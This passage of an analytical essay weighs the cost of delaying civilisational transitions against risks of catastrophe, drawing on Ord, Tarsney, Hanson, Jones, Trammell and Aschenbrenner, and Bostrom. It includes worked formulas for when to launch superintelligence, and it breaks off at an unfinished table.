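If value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, the time it takes for the reachable volume to shrink by 1 percent. This trade-off applies only to a civilisation that lasts for a very long time. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies takes 30 billion years, so a civilisation with only a billion years left would never get near the galaxies that become unreachable during the delay.

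Ord also gives a reason to worry less about the starlight that Bostrom says is going to waste. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could use matter this way would lose little from the starlight emitted before it arrived. It might even choose to wait, because the minimum energy needed for computing falls as the universe cools, although other researchers dispute how much it would gain. The galaxies that move out of reach during a delay would be a more lasting loss.

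All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density, which has become less certain. According to *ΛCDM* (2025), DESI, a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, found strong evidence of change, at 3 to 4 sigma, but physicists usually require 5 sigma for a discovery. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits the data with a simple model in which dark energy has recently weakened. That model gives a 94 percent probability that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. But the probability depends on the model, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a collapse as a remote possibility. For now the expansion is still speeding up, as Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*.

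If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating for good, distant galaxies would no longer move permanently out of reach, so a delay would no longer put any of them beyond us. If the universe then collapsed, every civilisation would have to end by a fixed date, so starting later would leave less time.

### A risk that never goes away

The exchange rates so far depend on the assumption that a civilisation that gets through its present dangers will almost certainly last until its end date. Tarsney drops this assumption to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He asks whether a charity would do more good by spending $1 million on reducing existential risk or on health programmes in poor countries.

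The health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately chooses a very low figure for the effect on survival. He supposes that all of humanity, working only on survival for 1,000 years, could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

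After those 1,000 years, there is a constant yearly chance r of an event that cancels the benefit. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place anyway. In slightly simplified notation, the expected benefit is

p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the added chance of survival, v_e is value per year on Earth, v_s is value per year at each settled star, n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that no cancelling event has yet happened. In the cubic model, settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and 300 million people live around an average star. In the steady-state model, people never leave the solar system, so the term for other stars drops out.

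The table shows the benefit of the survival grant as a multiple of the benefit of the health grant.

| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | Cubic model | Steady-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

The survival grant does more good if the yearly risk, r, is below 0.000135 (about 1 in 7,400) in the cubic model, or below 0.000000012 (about 1 in 83 million) in the steady-state model. These thresholds differ so much because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, while the integral of e^(−rt) is only 1/r. A tenfold fall in the yearly risk therefore makes survival 10,000 times as valuable while cubic growth dominates, compared with ten times as valuable on Earth alone.

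The figure of 4.4 trillion is about ten times too high, because Tarsney states that the supercluster has 200 trillion stars but calculates with ten times that number. The error doesn't affect either threshold. His cautious inputs matter more, because they lower the steady-state threshold. It would rise to 0.006 a year if $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and the solar system came to support 100 times as much value as Earth does now.

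Tarsney's model includes the date when settlement begins, though valuing a delay isn't his aim. Starting 500 years later lowers the cubic threshold only from 0.000135 to 0.000133. Starting d years late multiplies the value from other stars by e^(−rd), just as a discount rate of r would. A 300-year delay loses 3 percent of that value if r is 1 in 10,000, and 0.03 percent if r is 1 in a million.

The exchange rate between survival and delay changes greatly if nearly all value lies in space. If every cancelling event is also a catastrophe that ends civilisation for good, with a yearly risk of r, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 0.01/r years. That is 100 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 years at 1 in a million. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires a yearly risk of about 1 in a billion.

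Many people expect the risk to fall once humanity lives around many stars, since no asteroid or supervolcano could destroy every settlement. Tarsney is less confident, because distance may offer little protection against engineered diseases, war or hostile AI. If settlement did remove the risk, delaying it would do at least as much harm, because humanity would face the same risk during the wait and have a far more valuable future to lose.

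Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that relying on a single best guess is a mistake. Averaging over the possible values strengthens the case for reducing existential risk, because very low values of r make the future so valuable. But the average may then depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and he leaves open whether people should act on such probabilities.

### Losing territory to other civilisations

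Other civilisations might settle distant galaxies first. Bostrom restricts his estimate to one supercluster partly for this reason, since a larger region is more likely to include places others have already settled. Bayesian Investor wrote in 2007 that his conclusion would fail if most of the universe were very probably occupied already, but knew of no plausible argument that it was.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) begins with the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Life on Earth probably had to get through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there were n such steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the nth power of the time available. Most advanced life should therefore appear much later than we did, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years.

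They suggest that we are early because there is a deadline. Some civilisations are "grabby", meaning they expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and stop new civilisations from arising there. Once these civilisations have filled the universe, no others can appear.

The model has only three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, with six as their middle value. They work out how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as a typical date for one to start. They infer that such civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because slower ones would probably be visible in our sky by now.

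On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Ours could meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is about 0.15 percent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord considers reachable in an empty universe.

Competition increases the loss from delay. Suppose our neighbours are equally far away in every direction, expand as fast as we would, and would meet us in M years if we started now. If we start d years late, they advance while we wait, and the two sides then split what is left. Ignoring cosmic expansion, our territory shrinks by about 3d/(2M). If M is between 200 million and 2 billion years, each year of delay loses between one part in 1.3 billion and one part in 130 million of our territory, roughly 4 to 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion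 alone. A 300-year delay still loses at most about 0.0002 percent, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would make up for a delay of between 1.3 million and 13 million years.

The evidence for these neighbours is indirect. Tarsney cites an analysis by Sandberg and colleagues in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. The estimate of speed also depends on expansion being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving an obvious trace, in which case we can infer much less from an empty-looking sky. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and accept that their limit on speed would then not hold.

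How much lost territory matters depends on what neighbouring civilisations do with it. If they fill it with lives as good as those our descendants would have had, giving up a few galaxies does not reduce total value. Human extinction would also be a smaller loss than Bostrom's argument implies, because others would eventually settle the space we left empty. Our extinction would only delay the settlement of those galaxies, though by hundreds of millions or billions of years.

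## When waiting changes the future that arrives

Every calculation so far has compared two worlds that differ only in the date of the transition. During a real 300-year wait, however, the population would grow or shrink, each year would bring some danger, other technologies would arrive, and values and institutions would shift. Any of these can matter far more than the lost time.

### A pause in innovation

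In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects innovation almost to stop for several centuries, starting within about a hundred years. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Because fertility is falling, he expects world population to peak in about 30 years and then decline. The economy would shrink too, and innovation would fade until well after fertility rose again.

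Recent work on fertility supports the first part of this. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), find that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. In their model of 236 countries, fertility is trending down in 219 and levelling off in none. They see no economic force that would push it back up to the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman.

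To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson compares total output in a shrinking economy and a growing one. Let both have size 1 at the start. If the first halves every H years, its output over all future time is

∫ 2^(−t/H) dt = H/ln 2, from 0 to infinity.

If the second doubles every D years, its output over the next T years is

∫ 2^(t/D) dt = (D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1), from 0 to T.

Setting the two equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

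T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

T is how long the old growth would have had to continue to produce as much innovation as the entire decline.

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If women had 1.48 children on average, the population would halve every two generations, or 60 years. With these numbers, T is 43.3 years, and adding the 30 years before the decline gives about 73 years' worth of further innovation. The total rises to 92 years if fertility settles at 1.68 and falls to 58 if it settles at 1.05. Hanson thinks the method slightly overestimates what is left, because growth would slow before the peak.

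These figures count years of progress at the old pace, and that progress would take many more calendar years. Of the 43 years' worth that come after the peak, 28 arrive in the first 60 years of decline, and the other 15 are spread over all the time after that.

A small setback can therefore cause a very long delay. A technology that needs 60 more years' worth of innovation would arrive in about 100 years. If a setback raised the requirement to 70, the technology would arrive in about 208 years. If the requirement were 75, it would never arrive unless the economy recovered.

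Recovery would be slow as well. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson points out that innovation would return to its old pace only once the economy returned to its old size, or later if people had lost the habit of innovating. If the population halved every 60 years for three centuries and then doubled every 60 years for another three, and the economy shrank and grew in proportion, those 600 years would produce about 61 years' worth of innovation, a catch-up lag of roughly 540 years. The pause therefore resembles a long delay if recovery is complete, but changes where civilisation ends up if it isn't.

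### Stagnation on an emptying planet

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reaches a similar result with the semi-endogenous model described earlier. If the population falls at a constant rate η, income per person rises towards a ceiling:

final income ÷ present income = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

Here g is the present growth rate of productivity, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated research. If g and η are both 1 percent a year, income levels off 60 to 90 percent above today's. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, income would level off at 2.7 times today's level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero.

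He writes that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to complete half of its remaining rise, but those figures correspond to a population decline of 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, his formula gives about 49 to 73 years.

Hanson's estimate is very close to Jones's. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, 43 more years' worth of innovation raises it by 54 percent. Jones's formula gives 53 percent when the population halves every 60 years, with β at 3 and λ at 1. Both economists tie innovation to something that shrinks with the population, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

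One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a smaller world would still innovate, only more slowly, so productivity should rise forever. It does rise forever in Jones's model, but the yearly gains shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. If the population were small but constant instead of shrinking, living standards would rise without limit, though more and more slowly.

Jones also asks whether better policies, such as subsidies for having children, could restore growth. In his numerical example, the population falls by 0.5 percent a year without them. If society adopts the best policies early enough, population and income both grow indefinitely. If it waits until productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policies lead to stagnation. By then, knowledge per person is so high that additional people's ideas would add little to it, so the best policy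 no longer includes enough births to sustain growth.

If productivity growth starts at 1 percent, his equations imply that society has roughly two centuries before it reaches this point. Adopting the policies 300 years late would therefore lead to a different future, however good the policies were.

Jones stresses that he is not making a forecast. New medicine might lower death rates so far that the population grows despite low fertility, or groups with large families might become the majority. On the other hand, his model assumes that people never lose knowledge. If they lost it at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall. He cites Kremer's example of Tasmania, whose inhabitants had less technology after thousands of years than at the start.

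### Replacing the missing researchers

Another reader of Hanson's blog thought that much better institutions could produce more innovation than today, even with a tenth of the population. Hanson doubts this because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success.

Jones is more hopeful about finding people whose talent now goes to waste. In a 2021 lecture, he said that women made up 3 percent of American patent recipients in 1976 and still only 12 percent in 2016. Hundreds of millions of people in China and India are also gaining the chance to do research. He can imagine three to seven times as many researchers within a century, which would raise long-run income by 40 to 90 percent.

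But that gain could happen only once. If the population fell by 1 percent a year, tripling the share of people who do research would keep the number of researchers above today's for about 110 years, and a sevenfold increase would do so for about 195.

A third reader offered the Black Death as a counterexample, since Europe lost half its people and the Renaissance followed. But Europe's population eventually recovered, so the example suggests only that innovation can survive one large loss of people, which is much easier than surviving a decline that never ends.

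AI could make a larger difference, but automating research might not be enough to keep income growing. In the simple model from Jones's lecture, machines do a share α of research, and ideas grow in the long run at a rate of n/(β − α), where n is population growth. With β at about 3, as in the American economy, β − α would still be about 2 even if machines did all the research. Growth would still depend on population, because people would have to produce the machines. If productivity grew by 1 percent at first and the population shrank by 1 percent a year, income would level off 73 percent above today's with full automation, compared with 59 percent without any.

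A shrinking population stops mattering only when machines can also produce goods and more machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating every task leads to infinite income in about two centuries. If some tasks always require people, a falling population would tighten the bottleneck those tasks create. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* notes that similar models produce both a growth explosion and an empty planet. Much depends on whether machines can replace people before there are too few people to build them.

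Hanson thought developing human-level AI before the pause would be quite a challenge. That doubt now looks much weaker. In slides from February 2026, Jones noted that one AI model had already done better than any human on a two-hour coding exam at Anthropic, the company that built it, and models have improved a great deal since. Even on Hanson's figures, decades remain to automate physical work too.

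### Dangers during the wait

Humanity could also die out before the delayed transition arrives. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimate how high the natural part of this risk could be, using only how long humans have survived. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower.

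The table extends their limits to 300 years.

| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit on yearly risk | Risk over 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 2.1% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.34% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.03% |

These are upper limits, so the real risk may be much lower. The lowest limit is close to the earlier estimate based on a typical species lifespan. If the transition would end natural risk, even a risk one-tenth that size would outweigh the lost time.

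One problem with the method is that an extinct species can't study its own record, so the risk may have been high and our ancestors lucky. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. In their simplest model, the limits change by less than a factor of two, even if science usually takes billions of years to appear. When the risk is high, the few species that develop science in time mostly do so early, so they have short records. A long record like ours is therefore still good evidence that the risk is low.

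The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every species that could ask the question would then have a long record. The researchers consider this implausible. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development clearly varied.

A more serious limitation is that the method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Modern travel can spread a natural disease further than before, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Nuclear weapons are too recent for us to learn much about their danger from a long record of survival.

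Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on the annual natural risk. One such year per century would add about 0.1 percent to the extinction risk over 300 years. If every year were that dangerous, the total would be about 10 percent.

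Ord's own estimates are higher. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with AI alone accounting for one in ten. Leaving out AI reduces the total to about 7 percent, which would add up to roughly 20 percent over three centuries. Most of this remaining risk comes from engineered diseases and unforeseen technologies, so it would be lower if all technology stood still, but the estimate is a reasonable warning about a world that delays AI and keeps developing everything else.

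### Which technology comes first

Delaying one technology can change the order in which technologies arrive, but delaying everything does not. Suppose people learn to make extremely dangerous viruses in year 20 but cannot protect themselves until year 50, and each year in between carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The total risk over those 30 years is 26 percent.

| What is delayed | Unprotected years | Risk of extinction |
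|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 26% |
| Everything, by 300 years | 30 | 26% |
| Only the viruses, by 30 years | 0 | 0% |
| Only the protection, by 10 years | 40 | 33% |

Delaying everything by 300 years does not reduce this danger, but a well-chosen delay of 30 years removes it. Bostrom values a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at a delay of 10 million years, so by his estimate removing this danger would be worth a delay of about 260 million years.

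Bostrom calls the general strategy differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up those that protect against them. Ord also cites the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that human-made existential risk arises because technology advances faster than wisdom. On that view, waiting helps only if people become wiser in the meantime.

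Some protective technologies can be developed before a threat appears because they don't depend on knowing exactly what it will be. Good ventilation and air filters, for example, would reduce the spread of many airborne viruses, including ones that nobody has made yet. Scientists usually can't develop a vaccine until they know which virus they are fighting.

Without deliberate effort, however, the dangers of AI may arrive before its benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones observes that the weak links that slow the benefits may speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one. An AI system that was superhuman at programming and little else could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI could make the whole economy grow faster.

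A technology can also be hard to classify as dangerous or protective. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that it may be better for AI far more capable than humans to arrive before some other dangerous technologies, because a safe version could protect people from them. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and engineered diseases have a 5 percent chance, the total risk from facing both is 14.5 percent. If AI comes first and a safe version prevents the diseases, the total is 10 percent. Delaying AI until after the diseases would reduce the total risk only if the extra time brought the risk from AI below about 5.3 percent.

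### Values that last

A delay can also change who makes the decisions that later generations cannot undo. Ord thinks humanity's values might become locked in at some stage and, more generally, that society could settle into any of several lasting states. Small early differences might then determine which one.

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses both stagnation and lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his historical examples is Confucianism, which the Han dynasty adopted as its official philosophy and which remained influential in China for about two thousand years. Advanced AI might preserve a set of values for much longer, because software does not age and can make exact copies of itself. MacAskill therefore wants humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before any lock-in occurs.

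That is a reason to wait if values are improving, but MacAskill does not think moral progress is guaranteed. He argues, for example, that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Most of the world accepted slavery or serfdom in 1700, so a technology that could fix values permanently could have made that acceptance permanent if it had arrived then. By 2000, every country had at least formally abolished slavery. Waiting would have made an enormous difference in that case, but the progress could still be reversed over the next three centuries.

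Long stagnation might make people's values worse. The economist Benjamin Friedman has argued that people tend to become more tolerant and committed to democracy while their living standards are rising. MacAskill also worries that a stagnant society would spend longer with dangerous weapons before it developed defences against them, and that the people who eventually restarted progress might have worse values than ours.

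A long population decline would also change values by changing which groups make up the population. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has more than seven children per woman. Suppose that a group of one million people doubles every 25 years while the other ten billion people halve every 60 years. The group would make up half of humanity after about 234 years. This assumes that nearly all the children keep their parents' way of life, which is far from certain. If they did, the people who ended a 300-year pause would mostly descend from a group that is now a ten-thousandth of the population.

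Even a small lasting change in values can outweigh the lost time. If a future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, making every year 1 percent worse does as much harm as a delay of 10 million years. If a 300-year wait raises the chance of such a change by 0.003 percentage points, the expected loss from waiting doubles. An equal increase in the chance of a lasting 1 percent improvement would cancel the loss from the delay.

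### Whether a missed transition comes later

Calling something a delay also assumes that the transition will eventually come. The several independent origins of farming mentioned earlier support that assumption, and so does their timing. People in different regions took up farming within several thousand years of one another, after hundreds of thousands of years without it. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, and that once the climate became stable, competition between groups made farming almost unavoidable in the long run.

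Industrialisation is harder to judge because it happened independently only once. That is weak evidence that it was unlikely, since British methods spread so quickly that other regions had little time to develop their own. Ord gives the phonetic alphabet as another breakthrough that occurred only once.

Historians' explanations of the Industrial Revolution imply different answers about whether it could have happened later. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), emphasises Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to invent machines that replaced workers. Other countries could have met similar conditions later, so his account makes a delay fairly plausible. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), gives more weight to a community of European scholars who competed and shared ideas across borders, and whom no single ruler could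 silence. If industry needed a culture like that, industry might have appeared much later elsewhere, or not at all.

The difference between delaying a transition and losing it permanently matters even if the chance of losing it is tiny. On the billion-year plateau used earlier, a one in 3.3 million chance of permanent loss is as bad in expectation as a guaranteed delay of 300 years.

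## Models that weigh delay against the risk of catastrophe

Waiting can make AI safer, but people keep dying and other dangers continue in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this trade-off. The waits these models imply range from zero to millions of years, mainly because the models include different losses from delay and rest on different assumptions about what improves during the wait.

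### Background risk against launch risk

In the simplest model (Binder 2021), humanity runs a background risk of extinction every year until it launches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The launch carries its own one-off risk, but if it succeeds, both risks end. The aim is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving both. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety equals the background risk.

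Let h be the yearly background risk and P the chance that a launch in year t causes extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving both is

e^(−ht) × (1 − P).

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a share h and raises the second. If P falls at a steady rate s, the gain and the loss are equal when

P = h/(h + s).

With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls at 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches about 1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is 39 years. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, the launch threshold rises to 9 percent and the wait falls to 17 years. A government that fears its own destruction more than human extinction faces a higher background risk than humanity does, so by this rule it would launch too early for everyone else.

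The model depends heavily on the assumption that safety keeps improving. If s is zero, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, however dangerous the launch is, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone anyway. That conclusion makes sense only if the years people live before extinction count for nothing.

### Faster growth against a yearly extinction risk

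Binder's model leaves out economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for higher consumption.

In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached. If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, c₀ present consumption and u the well-being that consumption brings, the aim is to maximise

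e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, where δ is the annual risk of catastrophe, g is the annual growth rate with AI, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With δ at 1 percent and g at 10 percent, the expected loss of life from another year of AI is initially equivalent to 6 percent of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10 percent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption, so v rises. Society should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

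How soon that happens depends on the shape of the utility curve, which shows how well-being rises with consumption. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

The constant ū sets how much better life is than death, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the logarithm of consumption replaces the second term and well-being can rise without limit, but when γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū.

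| Utility curve | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent, the risk from another year of AI is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption from the outset, and society should never use it under any of these curves. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so how much the results change with the risk matters more than the totals.

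In this model, poorer people should accept more risk. When γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5, so 10 percent growth is worth a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the average American.

### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality may also fall by half. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

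| Utility curve | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, present well-being is 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption adds only one unit, a seventh of the new total. After discounting, ordinary growth would have delivered half of that gain, so AI adds a fourteenth, which gives the 7.1 percent figure.

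This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones discounts the future at 2 percent a year, and half of that is for mortality. If AI halves mortality, the rate falls to 1.5 percent and the future becomes worth a third more. By this calculation, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 25 percent for that benefit alone. Lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, as Jones puts it, because both change how long people live.

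Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future, but raises it if AI halves mortality. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, cutting the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points moves the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in the first case and from 30 to 91 percent in the second. The acceptable risk rises in the second case partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a 50 percent risk.

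These large figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Someone who gives full weight to the distant future could also wait, and get the same long lives later at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges this and says his calculations apply once waiting longer can no longer make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of a pause. An error in the original code caused it to return a local optimum instead of the best choice overall. With the error corrected in August 2025, the results show that some pauses are worthwhile after all.

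### When growth shortens a dangerous period

Both models so far treat AI as a separate danger that society can choose whether to accept. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider the possibility, which Ord also mentions, that each stage of development carries some risk for as long as it lasts.

In their first model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the risk over the whole climb gives

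total risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

The total risk comes from the earlier formula for how long technology takes to advance between levels, with the time spent at each level weighted by its danger. The chance of survival is e raised to minus the total risk. Doubling the speed of growth halves the time spent at every level and so halves the total risk. If technology stops advancing at a level where some risk remains, catastrophe is eventually certain.

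Faster growth can't save a civilisation if its yearly risk of catastrophe never falls far enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to make the world safer. While people are poor, they value extra consumption more than extra safety, so the yearly risk rises. As they get richer they spend more on safety, and the risk peaks and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The risk falls fast enough for lasting survival only if γ is above 1, the same condition that made Jones's society so cautious.

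In one example, the yearly risk is now 0.1 percent and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the long-run chance of survival is 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, stopping everything at the present level for 300 years would lower it to 48 percent. That delay would destroy about a quarter of the future's expected value, while the lost time alone would remove only 0.00003 percent of the value of a billion-year future.

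The example also assumes that growth never stops. If technology instead grew as a fixed power of time, the formula would give some chance of lasting survival only if the power were above 5, so with cubic growth catastrophe would be certain in the end. In practice, growth might still last long enough for the risk to become very small. The yearly risk falls by about 0.4 percent a year in the long run. At that pace, it would reach one in a billion after roughly 3,600 years, about half the 7,000-year limit on 2 percent growth given earlier.

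### When the danger comes from change itself

Faster growth is less clearly safer if people are in danger mainly while they develop new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk rise with the speed of progress to the power ζ. If progress goes twice as fast for half as long, total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1):

- If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers total risk by 29 percent.
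- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, because each new technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.
- If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises total risk by 41 percent.

These results change when a planner responds well to danger. Once society has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example for any ζ below 5. They say this partly reflects a convenient assumption that one safety measure can protect against several dangerous experiments at once. Wastewater monitoring for new diseases works that way, but laboratory safety equipment doesn't.

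Their result is most sensitive to the assumption that everything relevant speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve only with time. If technology grows slowly enough, humanity may survive forever, but a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. AI could resemble this case if its capabilities advance faster while laws and safety research develop no faster than before.

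In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is more careful than "faster is safer", since it allows for a speed beyond which further acceleration adds risk.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's model leaves future generations out and considers only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now rather than never increases life expectancy if

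(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97 percent. The length of the new lives matters a great deal. If people could expect only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were also twice as good.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. A patient may benefit from waiting for a safer operation, but not from waiting too long. To find the best time, Bostrom compares launching now with launching slightly later.

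Let mortality be m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. Launching now gives an average of (1 − P)/m₁ more years of life. Waiting for a short time dt

- adds dt years of ordinary life
- adds sP/m₁ × dt years, because the launch becomes safer
- removes m₀(1 − P)/m₁ × dt years, because some people die before the launch.

At the best moment the gains equal the loss, so m₁ + sP = m₀(1 − P), and the rule is to launch when

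P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

Binder's rule is the special case in which m₀ is the background risk of extinction and m₁ is zero. Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix by writing out total expected life-years and setting the derivative to zero. With a starting risk of P₀, his formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/s) × ln[P₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

which is the time P₀ takes to fall to the threshold.

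Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at 10 percent a year. With m₀ at 0.025 and m₁ at 0.0007, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. About 21 percent of people alive today die in the meantime. Even so, launching at that point gives an average remaining life of about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to 0.3 percent but leave an average of only about 430 years, because most people would die before the launch.

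Bostrom measures safety progress as the fraction of the risk that disappears each year. A risk that falls by a tenth each year falls slightly faster than in this example, so the threshold is 18.6 percent and the wait 9.4 years. His formula gives the following waits, in years:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
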